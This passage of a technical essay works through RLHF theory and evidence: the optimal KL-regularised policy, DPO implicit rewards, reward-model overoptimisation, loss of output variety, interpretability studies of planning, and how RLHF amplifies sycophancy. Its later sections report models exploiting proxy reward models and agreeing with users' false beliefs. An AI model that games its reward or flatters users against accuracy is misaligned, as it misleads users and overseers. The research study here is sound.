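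V is the lookahead value of a partial answer, and it is zero once the answer is complete. Q is the score of a token: its immediate reward plus the lookahead value of the text it leads to. Blondel and colleagues set β to 1 and count the reference model's log probability as part of the reward, which is equivalent. RLHF normally gives a reward only when the answer is finished, so r(s, a) is zero for every token except the last, and the score of every earlier token is entirely lookahead value.

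As written, the equations have to be solved backwards from the last token. But adding a token to a text always produces the same longer text, with no element of chance, and this allows a shortcut. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, use the known result that

V(s) = β · ln E_ref[exp(r/β), given s]

The lookahead value can be calculated by having the reference model finish the text many times, averaging exp(r/β) over the finished answers, taking the logarithm and multiplying by β. The optimal policy therefore depends on how the reference model would continue the text, not on how a better writer would. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) uses the same calculation to estimate the value of a prompt from a few sampled responses.

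The size of β determines which continuations count most. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) describes the two extremes. With a very large β, the lookahead value is the average reward of the reference model's continuations. As β approaches zero, it becomes the reward of the best continuation.

### An opening that pays only if followed through

Suppose an answer can begin with token A or token B, and the reference model chooses them equally often. After B, the reward is always 1. After A, the reference model writes an ending with reward 2 one time in ten, and otherwise the reward is 0.

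At β = 1, the average of exp(r/β) is 0.1 × e² + 0.9, or about 1.64, after A and e, or about 2.72, after B. The optimal policy therefore picks A with probability 1.64/(1.64 + 2.72), or about 0.38. At β = 0.25, the averages are 0.1 × e⁸ + 0.9, or about 299, after A and e⁴, or about 54.6, after B, so the policy picks A with probability of about 0.85.

| β | Lookahead value after A | Lookahead value after B | Chance of choosing A | Chance of the good ending after A |
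|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 | 1 | 48% | 12% |
| 1 | 0.49 | 1 | 38% | 45% |
| 0.25 | 1.43 | 1 | 85% | 99.7% |

A strong penalty keeps the policy close to an even split between A and B, and a moderate one lets it move towards B, the safe opening. When β falls below about 0.46, the optimum favours A, even though answers that begin with A average only 0.2 under the reference model. This is because the policy will then follow A with the rare good ending almost every time. If it learned to open with A without learning that ending, it would score much worse than by choosing B.

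Zhou and colleagues use a similar example to criticise an earlier method, controlled decoding, which steers the reference model by the average reward of its continuations. In the example, the reference model's continuations from one branch always get a reward of 0.1, while those from the other get 1 with probability 0.05 and otherwise 0. As the penalty approaches zero, controlled decoding always takes the first branch because its average is higher. The optimal policy takes the second branch and then follows the continuation that gets the reward of 1.

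Their own method, Q♯, trains a separate network to predict the distribution of rewards that the reference model's continuations would earn, and uses that prediction to adjust each token's probability. On school arithmetic problems, it raised the accuracy of Meta's Llama 3 8B from 69.1% to 78.4%. Controlled decoding reached 77.8%, but its KL divergence from the reference model was more than twice that of Q♯. On harder problems, a separate network with 1 billion parameters improved a 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 60.6% to 63.1%. In these systems the language model's weights never change and a small separate network supplies the information about the future, so the output can reflect lookahead that the language model itself does not perform.

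### Predicting a good rating and planning for one

If a policy matches the exact solution, its behaviour alone cannot show whether it plans or only matches ratings. Let the reward again be the logarithm of the chance that a rater calls an answer good, with β = 1. The lookahead value V(s) is then the logarithm of the chance that an answer beginning with s will be rated good. A predictor conditioned on a good rating uses this value to give the right probability to the first word of a well-rated text, while a planner that aims for a good rating, under the same penalty for departing from the reference model, uses it to choose its first word. The predictor and the planner give every token exactly the same probability.

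At the optimum, matching ratings and looking ahead are the same input-output behaviour. Both descriptions are right about every answer the policy would give to its training prompts, so those answers can't be used to choose between them. The descriptions can still differ on what the network represents and what it would do if its beliefs or its grader changed.

The equivalence also makes it too easy to describe a model as pursuing a reward. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) prove in *From r to Q* that rewards for single tokens correspond one-to-one with the token scores defined above. Any language model's raw outputs can serve as such scores, so every language model is the optimal policy for some reward, including base models and even a network with random weights. Rafailov and colleagues note that this reward may not be smooth or well-behaved. Saying that a chatbot acts as though it maximises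 some reward therefore doesn't distinguish it from any other language model. An informative claim would have to specify a reward that is simpler than a list of the model's own probabilities and that predicts what the model does in new situations.

### The reward implicit in a policy

The formula for the optimum can also be run in reverse. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · ln(π_opt(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β · ln Z(x)

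Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative to training with a separate reward model, uses this relation. It treats the policy in training as if it were already the optimum for some reward, calculates that reward from the policy's probabilities, and adjusts the weights until the reward fits the raters' comparisons. The term with Z(x) is the same for any two answers to one prompt, so it cancels, leaving β · ln(π/π_ref), the implicit reward. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has made the preferred answer twenty times as likely and the rejected one half as likely. Their implicit rewards are 0.30 and −0.07, and the Bradley-Terry formula then gives a 59% chance that a rater prefers the first.

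At the optimum, a single token's implicit reward is r(s, a) + V(s + a) − V(s), the amount by which the token improves or worsens the answer's prospects. In the example with A and B at β = 0.25, the lookahead value before the first token is 1.29. Choosing A raises it to 1.43, so A's implicit reward is about 0.13, while B's is −0.29. The good ending after A adds another 0.57.

Rafailov and colleagues examined these token-level rewards in a 2.8-billion-parameter model they had trained with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. They introduced two errors into a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changing the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the position from entry-level to management. The implicit reward was low on the wrong words and changed little elsewhere, although the training had compared only whole summaries. This suggests that training on whole answers can teach a model which parts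 of an answer matter. However, the evidence is a few hand-picked examples, and noticing that a salary contradicts the post requires looking back at the prompt, not ahead. One can also calculate implicit rewards for any pair of models from their output probabilities, so finding them does not show that a network stores lookahead values internally.

### How a network could get the value right

No network could calculate the lookahead value by listing every continuation. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token continuations. Blondel and colleagues show that the computation needed for an explicit conversion grows exponentially with the length of the answer.

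A trained network has to approximate the value, and it could do so in different ways. It might store associations, for example that answers which open by restating the question tend to score well. Or it might predict, while producing the opening, how the answer will end and how good that ending would be. Both methods could give the same probabilities on familiar prompts. They would differ on a prompt where the usual opening leads to a bad ending, because the stored association would still favour that opening.

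A toy task shows how large the gap can be. In a star graph, several paths of equal length lead out from a central node, and the model must write the path from the centre to a given goal. Only the first step is hard, because the model must work out which path ends at the goal. After that, it only has to follow the edges. Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan showed that models trained on next-token prediction learn the shortcut of choosing the first step at random and following that path to its end. With five paths, they are right 20% of the time.

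Zhou and colleagues tried to correct the shortcut with further training. REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, left accuracy at or below chance. DPO reduced it to zero by making both the preferred and the rejected paths less likely. But when a separate network learned the values and guided the model, accuracy was close to perfect. The reward favoured looking ahead in every case, and the values were learnable, yet updating the policy directly did not teach it to look ahead. Zhou and colleagues suspect that a shortcut, once learned, is hard to unlearn.

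Blondel and colleagues interpret failures of this kind as problems with reaching the optimum, not with next-token prediction itself. A perfect next-token predictor would also look ahead, since its probabilities are sums over possible futures. But they acknowledge that the policy's task is harder than the reward model's, because the policy must estimate the value of all possible endings from the beginning alone. They leave open how much a model gains from writing out its reasoning first.

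### How close training comes to the optimum

Blondel and colleagues also bound the effect of errors in the token scores. If no score is off by more than ε and answers have at most T tokens, the KL divergence between the policy and the optimum is at most 2Tε (with β = 1). They add that some transformer can make ε arbitrarily small, provided that its internal representations grow with the vocabulary.

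The bound guarantees less for long answers than for short ones. With a maximum of 500 tokens and a worst error ε of 0.01, it allows a divergence of 10. At that divergence, answers sampled from the policy are typically about 22,000 times more likely under the policy than under the optimum. The true gap may be much smaller. But ε is the worst error over every possible partial answer, including those that never appeared in training, and the existence of a good network does not mean that training will find it.

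Training can go wrong in the example with A and B. At the start, the average reward is 0.6, while answers beginning with A average 0.2 and those beginning with B earn 1. The first policy-gradient updates therefore make A less likely, even if the penalty is weak enough that the best-scoring policy favours A. Without a penalty, updates keep making A less likely until the good ending follows it more than half the time, and as A becomes rarer, the policy gets fewer chances to learn that ending. If training stops early, the policy may nearly always choose B, the safer option.

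Without a KL penalty, the closed formula no longer applies. The ideal policy would always give a top-scoring answer, and its lookahead value would be the highest reward still within reach, which is planning in a fairly strict sense. Real runs end well before reaching this ideal. How close they get depends on their length, their step size and which answers the policy happened to try. The reference model still matters because it determined what the policy tried first. The loss of variety that researchers measure in trained models is consistent with a drift toward the ideal policy.

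### When a higher score stops meaning a better answer

The analysis so far takes the reward as given. The future reward that the best-scoring policy maximizes is a score from the reward model, not a person's reaction, and pushing this score up eventually makes answers worse.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure this carefully. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with it and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimised against a proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, and recorded the gold model's score. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept.

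In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed

best-of-n: d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · ln d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and the second at d = exp(a/b − 1). The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

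Best-of-n sampling involves no policy training or foresight. The model generates several answers as usual, and the sampler keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Over-optimisation still occurs, so a model can exploit its reward model without planning to or having any information that the reward model exists. Over-optimisation is partly an ordinary selection effect. If a proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise of equal variance, then on average only half of an apparent gain is real. This effect alone would slow the gold score's rise without reversing it, so Gao and colleagues infer that the fall has another cause, such as noise that behaves differently at the extremes.

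They also compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, expecting the larger one to over-optimise faster. Both reached their best gold score after moving about the same distance from the starting point. This suggests that exploiting the proxy does not depend mainly on the policy's ability, though two model sizes from 2022 are weak evidence about current models. Most runs used no KL penalty. Adding one worked like stopping early and gave no better gold score for the same KL divergence, although they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

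DPO has the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's verdicts are used as the gold score. Rafailov and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they searched for the most likely summaries under their DPO model, which their theory treats as a search for high reward. Keeping five candidate texts during the search improved the win rate by 10 to 15%, but with more candidates the summaries became extremely long and the win rate fell.

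More recent work relates the limit to the amount of human data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, assume that the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. They prove that a policy trained on M comparisons, within a KL divergence of K, can improve on the reference model by at most

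σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The part with K helps to explain something that Korbak and colleagues had listed as a gap in the Bayesian view, namely that reward in RLHF rises roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence. The part with M sets a ceiling that rises very slowly. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 37%.

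Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The best gold score grew with the square root of ln M, as predicted, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. The same law held when, instead of using best-of-n, they approximated the closed-form optimum directly by taking 8,192 answers from the reference model to each test prompt and reweighting them by exp(r/β). A policy that reached the optimum exactly would therefore still be limited by what its reward model had learned from the raters' comparisons.

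## Planning within a single answer, before and after fine-tuning

If a policy matched the exact solution, its choice of first word would depend on every possible ending. Real chatbots only approximate such a policy, so experiments are needed to find out whether they look ahead. Researchers first looked for traces of planning in the text of the answers.

### Answers built on the same phrases

Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, compared base models from the Llama 2 and OLMo families with chat models developed from them using RLHF. They had each model answer 80 short prompts 100 times each. For a prompt about the main differences between Python and JavaScript, nearly all of the chat model's answers shared several long phrases, word for word and in the same order, with different text in between.

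Li and colleagues call these phrases anchor spans. To find them, they aligned the 100 answers with a bioinformatics program and looked for stretches of at least 30 characters that fell in the same place in at least 20 answers. The base model's answers had no such structure. In the tuned models, the most common ten-word sequence appeared in about 60% of the answers to a prompt on average, almost twice the share for base models. The answers were most alike at the beginning and the end.

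A general lack of variety does not fully explain this. Li and colleagues restricted the base models to more likely tokens, so that both sets of answers contained similar numbers of distinct word sequences. Even then, the tuned models' answers varied mostly between the anchor spans. When a tuned model continued its own text, the top token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for base models. On human-written text, the tuned models' predictions were slightly less certain than the base models'.

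Li and colleagues interpret the anchor spans as an implicit blueprint. Planning is useless if the current choice doesn't affect what comes next, and hard if later steps are very random, because a good opening may still lead to a bad ending. So a model that has to write a long, coherent answer benefits from being able to predict its own later text. RLHF might teach it to keep returning to phrases it can reliably continue from.

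### Does a predictable answer show a plan?

To test for foresight more directly, Li and colleagues used probes, simple classifiers trained to extract information from a model's internal activity. The probes used activity from one of the last layers of Llama 2 7B to predict the tokens one, two and three places beyond the next one. They were more accurate for the tuned model than for the base model.

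But less random text is easier to predict even if the model hasn't planned it. If the top token has a probability of 0.9 at every step, someone who always guesses the top token will get three in a row right 73% of the time. At 0.7, that drops to 34%. Li and colleagues themselves say that the tuned model's future tokens are easier to predict because the model generates more predictable text. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give the extreme example of a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its future tokens, but writing that sequence takes no planning.

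Another result from Li and colleagues favours this simpler reading. Probes on the base model's activity predicted the tuned model's text better than probes on the tuned model's activity predicted the base model's text. The base model did not write the tuned model's text, so the success of the probes on its activity cannot depend on a plan for that text.

The habit account also predicts anchor spans. Training strengthens phrases that often appear in high-scoring answers, so it could fix an answer's opening, middle and ending without the model representing any of them in advance.

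Later work found where in an answer tuned models lose randomness. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step, in base and tuned Llama models. It is the exponential of the average entropy per token, so an even choice among four tokens gives 4, while a 90–10 split between two gives about 1.4. According to *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a thesis that includes this work, tuning concentrates probability sharply in the early part of an answer. Early choices may therefore settle much of what follows, and planning would be most useful there, but the measurement does not show that the model anticipates their consequences.

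### Which training stage reduces variety

Li and colleagues compared base models with chat models that had been through the whole process, so their results cannot separate the effect of ratings from that of supervised fine-tuning. The developers of the open model family Olmo 3 released copies of the models after each training stage, so Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) could study the stages separately in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They tested 13 models, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks. For each prompt, they drew 16 answers and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

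The Think models learned to reason from about 2.3 million examples written by two other AI models. The Instruct models started from the first Think model and trained on examples from a wider range of sources. The RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without supervised fine-tuning or DPO. The changes below are percentages of the base model's variety.

| Models | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
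|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning alone can therefore remove most of a model's variety. How much is lost depends on the examples, since Instruct's broader data restored some of what Think had lost. But the reinforcement learning here used automatic checks, and a GPT model judged some of the preference pairs for DPO, so the figures do not measure how much variety training on human ratings would remove. Other researchers have found that RLHF with PPO reduces the variety of summaries. A loss of variety isn't inevitable, though. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that, depending on the model and the data, answers can also be more varied than the text they are supposed to match.

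The Olmo results also suggest that anchor spans may not be typical of newer models. On a story-writing task, Think's score for variety of wording rose from the base model's 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Think was telling similar stories in different words, and an AI judge preferred them to the base model's stories more than 97% of the time. Some of the lost variety doesn't hurt users, because when a model stops making mistakes, its answers vary less. Karouzos and colleagues attribute only 38% of the drop in variety on one set of programming problems to narrowing among correct answers, but 83% on an instruction-following test.

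### What the loss of variety means for the predictor account

The loss of variety seems to count against the conditioned-predictor account, since a Bayesian update would have kept equally good alternatives. Li and colleagues provide further evidence against it. They found that tuned models predict other people's text worse than their base models do, even when the text comes from chat assistants' conversations and even after further training on that text. But a predictor of only the best-rated answers might also do badly on ordinary chat data, so this evidence is weaker than it first appears.

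Hubinger and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to pretraining and RLHF using the KL divergence in opposite directions, which would not require the model to have any aims. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) complicate this explanation in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They show that the usual intuition, that one direction of the KL divergence favours a single answer and the other covers them all, does not carry over simply to this kind of training. The reward, the reference model, and the type and strength of the penalty together determine the target. With a weak penalty and equal rewards, they find that both directions tend to specify a concentrated target.

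A small difference in reward is enough to cause this loss of variety. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives the example of a person who hardly cares which of two synonyms a sentence uses. Suppose raters choose the first word 55% of the time and the reference model uses the two equally often. The optimal policy then uses the first word 55% of the time at β = 1, 88% at β = 0.1, and 98% at β = 0.05. A small β acts like the agreement of many raters. The loss of variety is therefore evidence that the model is not a predictor conditioned on a single good rating, but the model could still be one conditioned on overwhelming evidence of approval.

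Raters' tastes may also contribute. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) find that raters favour familiar text, which they call typicality bias. Suppose three equally correct answers have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% under the reference model, and each one's reward is β times the logarithm of its probability. The optimum then squares these probabilities and rescales them to 78%, 20% and 2%. Even a perfect reward model would not prevent this, because the bias is part of what raters prefer.

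*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse mainly to the objective itself. Maximising the average reward of finished answers favours a single type of answer, as Korbak and colleagues had pointed out for training without a penalty. None of these explanations involves planning ahead. Researchers have to examine a model's internal computations to find out whether it represents a later word while writing an earlier one.

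### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

The best-known evidence comes from *On the biology of a large language model* (2025), in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked it to complete the couplet. Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have improvised, choosing a rhyme only after writing most of the line, or it could have chosen "rabbit" first and written the line to end with it.

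To tell these apart, Lindsey and colleagues trained a second network that breaks Haiku's internal activity into features. Only a few features are active at any time, and each ideally stands for one concept. At the line break, before Haiku began the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature there, Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words leading up to the ending changed too, because a comparison with "like" suits a rabbit but not a habit. The researchers could also make Haiku end the line with "green", which doesn't rhyme, by inserting a feature for that word.

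This fully counts as planning within an answer, because the model represented a later word early enough to shape the words before it. However, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's the plan?* that the evidence is a few persuasive examples from a single closed model, which outsiders cannot reproduce. Anthropic had also already fine-tuned Haiku, so without a comparison with its base model, the experiment cannot show which stage of training produced the planning.

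### Two criteria for planning

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) turned the idea behind the rhyme experiment into a test that others could apply. In this test, a feature counts as planning for a later token only if it meets two criteria.

The first is future-token encoding. The researchers pass the feature's direction through the model's output layer to see which tokens it promotes. The later token must be among those it promotes most.

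The second is precursor influence. The researchers subtract the feature at an early position and let the model continue from there. The next token and at least one token between it and the planned token must change, and the planned token must disappear. They call it improvisation if a feature promotes the later token but affects the output only immediately before that token appears.

They applied the test to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, using short programming problems. One problem was to sort a list of school subjects and marks by mark. In Python, a programmer can write

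sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])

where x[1] means the second item in each pair, because Python counts from 0. When the model is about to write the comma after "marks", a feature that promotes "1" is already active. With that feature suppressed, the model writes a closing bracket in place of the comma and ends the function. The "1" never appears, and the program fails its tests. The comma is only needed if the sorting rule follows, so the model was writing it partly because of a token that came several places later.

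Gemma-2-2B finished the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but no feature met both criteria. Features that promoted "habit" had an effect only at the last word. A good rhyme therefore doesn't prove that a model planned it, and two models can produce one in different ways.

Subtracting a feature sometimes produced nonsense, which may mean the intervention broke the model rather than removing a plan. If the planned token was already in the prompt, the feature might only have been copying it. Nainani and colleagues excluded these cases and could classify the model as planning or improvising on only 24 of 60 problems.

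### Before and after instruction tuning

The instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B can be compared with its base model on those 24 problems. The tuned model planned on 13 of them and improvised on 11.

| Problems on which the tuned model | Tuned model solved | Base model solved |
|---|---|---|
| Planned (13) | 100% | 54% |
| Improvised (11) | 100% | 100% |

Nainani and colleagues used only problems that the tuned model had solved, so its perfect scores are uninformative by themselves. The base model's scores are more informative. All six of its failures were on planning problems, which would happen only about 1% of the time if the failures had fallen at random among the 24 problems. But planning problems may simply be harder, and a weaker model would then fail on them for other reasons.

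Nainani and colleagues therefore looked for planning inside the base model and found it in many cases. One problem asked for the nth tetrahedral number, which is n(n+1)(n+2)/6. Both the base model and the tuned model had features for the "2" in the last factor while they were still writing the start of the formula. The base model also had features for a minus sign, which led it to write a wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, it wrote the correct one. On another problem, the tuned model planned to sort a list of digits, while the base model planned to take the largest digit and failed. In these examples, tuning seems to have improved the model's choice of what to plan for without creating its ability to plan.

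Maar and colleagues compared a broader set of 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, testing both the base and instruction-tuned versions of nearly all of them. They calculated the average difference in a model's activity between lines ending in one rhyme sound and lines ending in another, then added that difference to the model's activity at the end of a couplet's first line. In one example, Gemma2 9B without steering followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words rhyming with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

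The researchers also checked whether models choose the words in the middle of a line to set up its rhyme. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked each model to fill in the missing word. Even with no sign that the line came from a poem, every model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. When the researchers had steered the second line towards a different rhyme, the models chose words with the new rhyme at close to the usual rate.

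Both base and tuned models showed these effects, though tuned models generally scored higher and also rhymed better. Maar and colleagues found that rhyming ability and the planning measures rise together, so some of the gain may come from tuned models being better at recognising that the task is to write a couplet.

Hanna and Ameisen found no consistent advantage for tuned models. They tested models on sentences in which a small word must agree with a later one. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an" if it is going to write "accountant". On this task, base versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 models did slightly better than the tuned versions. The tuned versions did much better on sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where a model has to write "is" because the answer is 1. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the training data explain the difference,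 since the first task resembles ordinary text and the second involves arithmetic, which instruction tuning emphasises.

### Planning grows with size, but not evenly

Hanna and Ameisen mainly studied how model size affects planning, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always wrote "a", even before "accountant", while the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. The small models often had information about what came next but still didn't choose earlier words to fit it. On the counting task, for example, they would write "there are 1 dog".

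In the larger models, features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article, and they helped activate other features that promoted "an". Removing these features made "an" less likely where it was correct, and strengthening them made it more likely. The effects on "a" were close to zero. Because "a" is more common, a model can usually get the article right by defaulting to "a", and it needs the later word mainly when "an" is correct.

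The results for couplets were less impressive. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time. Hanna and Ameisen found forward planning, in which information about the rhyme affects the last word, but little backward planning, in which the target word also shapes the words leading up to it. Near the end of the second line, features that mark the approaching line end caused the model to retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line. Steering the model towards a new rhyme changed the middle of the line, but the changed words led up to the new rhyme no better than the original ones did.

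This conflicts with Maar and colleagues' finding that every model they tried, including Qwen3 models, prepares for a line's rhyme by the middle of the line. The two groups measured preparation differently. Maar and colleagues hid the first line and tested which rhyme the second line suggested by itself, whereas Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model towards the new rhyme while it chose the last word, which could hide a weak effect of the earlier words. Hanna and Ameisen also missed many rhyme features in their search. These models probably prepare a little when writing couplets, but how much of a line they plan remains uncertain.

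The researchers did find some planning over a few words. When they strengthened a feature for "night" while a model was continuing a children's story, the model sometimes wrote "in the night", with words before "night" that fit it. Strengthening a feature for "dream" produced "had a recurring dream". Even in the largest model, only about 10% of the steered continuations contained the target word, stayed coherent and adapted the preceding text to fit that word.

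### Information that is present but not used

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested whether a model uses the information that a probe can find. They studied 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break in rhyming verse could often predict the word that would end the second line, about eight tokens later. On ordinary text, probes looking eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies, so the signal was specific to rhyming.

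The researchers then used activation patching, which copies a model's internal activity from one prompt into its processing of another. One pair of first lines ended in "a sudden sense of fright" and "a sudden sense of fear". When they copied the activity at "fear" into the prompt with "fright", a model completed the couplet with "and hoped that someone would appear". This shows that activity at the last word controls the rhyme, but it is weak evidence of planning, because the intervention may only have changed which word the model was rhyming with.

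The line break is a better place to look, since any information about the rhyme there must have come from earlier in the text. When Ma and Rui replaced the activity at the line break in every layer, Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme 67% of the time. None of the other 13 models did so more than 7% of the time. Probes also found the rhyme at the line break in some of these models, but the models still relied almost entirely on the rhyme word itself. In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads, the components that move information between positions, carried most of the rhyme information to the line break.

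Hanna and Ameisen found a similar result with stories. They asked models to introduce a new animal in the next sentence, and probes at the end of the prompt could often predict which animal the model would name. But when they replaced all the activity at that position with activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal, the model switched to that animal less than 10% of the time. The sentences needed little preparation anyway, since the adjectives in a phrase like "a small, curious fox" would suit many animals.

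The same objection applies to Li and colleagues' probes. Even if a tuned model's activity contains more information about the next few tokens, the model may not use that information to choose the current one. A successful probe alone therefore cannot establish planning, though an intervention that finds no effect at one position does not rule out planning elsewhere.

### Where the planning comes from

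Base models can plan for a nearby word without RLHF. Next-token prediction encourages this because a model that anticipates "accountant" will predict "an" better. The more elaborate mechanism at the line break also appears before fine-tuning. Maar and colleagues could steer rhymes from that position in both the base and the tuned versions of Gemma3 27B. This supports Hubinger and colleagues' expectation that learning to predict human text would by itself produce some planning mechanisms.

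Fine-tuning can make this machinery more effective or direct it at a better target, but the evidence doesn't show how much of the change comes from ratings. Instruction tuning, narrowly defined, is supervised fine-tuning, but developers often add training on preferences or automatic rewards before they release an "instruct" model. These comparisons treat all the training between the base model and the release as one step. Applying Nainani and colleagues' criteria to the Olmo 3 models after each stage could separate the effects.

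Hanna and Ameisen suggest why reinforcement learning in particular might encourage planning. In pretraining, a model that fails to predict "an" is still given the correct article before it has to predict the noun, so poor preparation does little harm. In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own mistake, and the whole answer may score worse. The argument is plausible and would apply to human ratings as well as automatic tests, but they did not test it. The failures on the star-graph task show that rewarding a model for looking ahead does not always make it do so.

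In all these experiments, the models planned for a word, a rhyme sound or a piece of code. None of the features identified represents a rater's approval or the score an answer will get. The mechanisms also vary from task to task. In Gemma2 9B, the attention heads that carry rhyme information contribute little to answering questions, and Hanna and Ameisen describe planning in Qwen3 as piecemeal. This looks more like a collection of skills for producing text than a general method for getting high ratings.

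However, these methods would probably have missed any representation of approval. Nainani and colleagues identify a planning feature by the token it promotes, and no single token corresponds to an answer that raters will like. Hanna and Ameisen note that researchers could also trace a model's processing back from a more general action, such as refusing a request or making a suggestion, but that few have tried. Evidence about approval has to come from other experiments, including those that look for internal estimates of a score.

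## Flattery and convincing errors: does pleasing raters require a model of the rater?

Rhyming couplets and sorting code have little to do with approval, so experiments on them could easily miss a model's aim to please people, if it has one. Sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy) and wrong answers that people accept as right are much more closely connected with approval.

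Flattery and convincing errors can both earn good ratings, but neither obviously requires a model of the rater. To agree with a user, a language model has to register what the user thinks, but not that anyone will rate the reply. In ordinary RLHF, the user and the rater are usually different people, so finding the user's opinion inside a network does not show that the network represents a rater.

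### How a little agreement becomes a lot

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the exact solution of the RLHF objective to work out when training makes a model agree more often with false beliefs. Take a prompt in which the user states something false. Let p be the probability that the reference model agrees, m₁ the average of exp(r/β) over its agreeing answers, and m₀ the average over the answers that correct the user. The best-scoring policy then agrees with probability

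p·m₁ / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀)

Agreement rises if m₁ is larger than m₀ and falls if m₁ is smaller. Suppose the reference model agrees 20% of the time, agreeing answers score 1 and corrections score 0.5. The best-scoring policy then agrees 29% of the time at β = 1 and 65% of the time at β = 0.25. If the reference model agrees only 1% of the time, the policy agrees just 7% of the time at β = 0.25. Training therefore has little agreement to amplify in a model that is confident of the facts whatever the user believes.

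When the KL penalty is weak, training can increase agreement even where corrections score better on average. As in the earlier example with openings A and B, a few agreeing responses with very high scores can outweigh the rest.

The reward gap comes from the raters' comparisons. A rater may prefer the agreeing answer because it seems kinder, even without sharing the user's belief, or because the rater holds the same mistaken belief. If shared mistakes matter a lot, sycophancy should grow most when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but did not test it.

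They did measure how often reward models favour agreement. For each prompt containing a user's mistake, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. On these prompts, picking the best-scoring of several ordinary answers made sycophancy more common, and the effect grew with the number of answers, while on the other prompts it made sycophancy less common.

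This could happen without the model learning anything about raters, as with over-optimisation under best-of-n sampling. But the reward models favoured the correction on most prompts, so a general reward for flattery is too simple an explanation. Even so, across the full set of prompts, the model was more sycophantic after PPO training than before it.

### The heads that carry an opinion

The formula treats the model as a source of answers and doesn't explain how an opinion in the prompt changes them. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) traced this process inside three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*. They mainly studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and engineering. In one version of each prompt, the user added an incorrect belief, such as "I believe the answer is (B)".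 A wrong opinion could change the model's answer on about a third of the questions it reliably answered correctly without help.

Chen and colleagues studied the questions on which this happened. They copied the model's internal activity from the plain prompt into the prompt with the opinion, one layer at a time, and checked whether the right answer came back. This test alone could not separate reading the opinion from choosing an answer, so they made another version of the prompt with no opinion, in which the right answer and a wrong one swapped letters. The model's output also changes from D to B in this version, but only because B is now correct.

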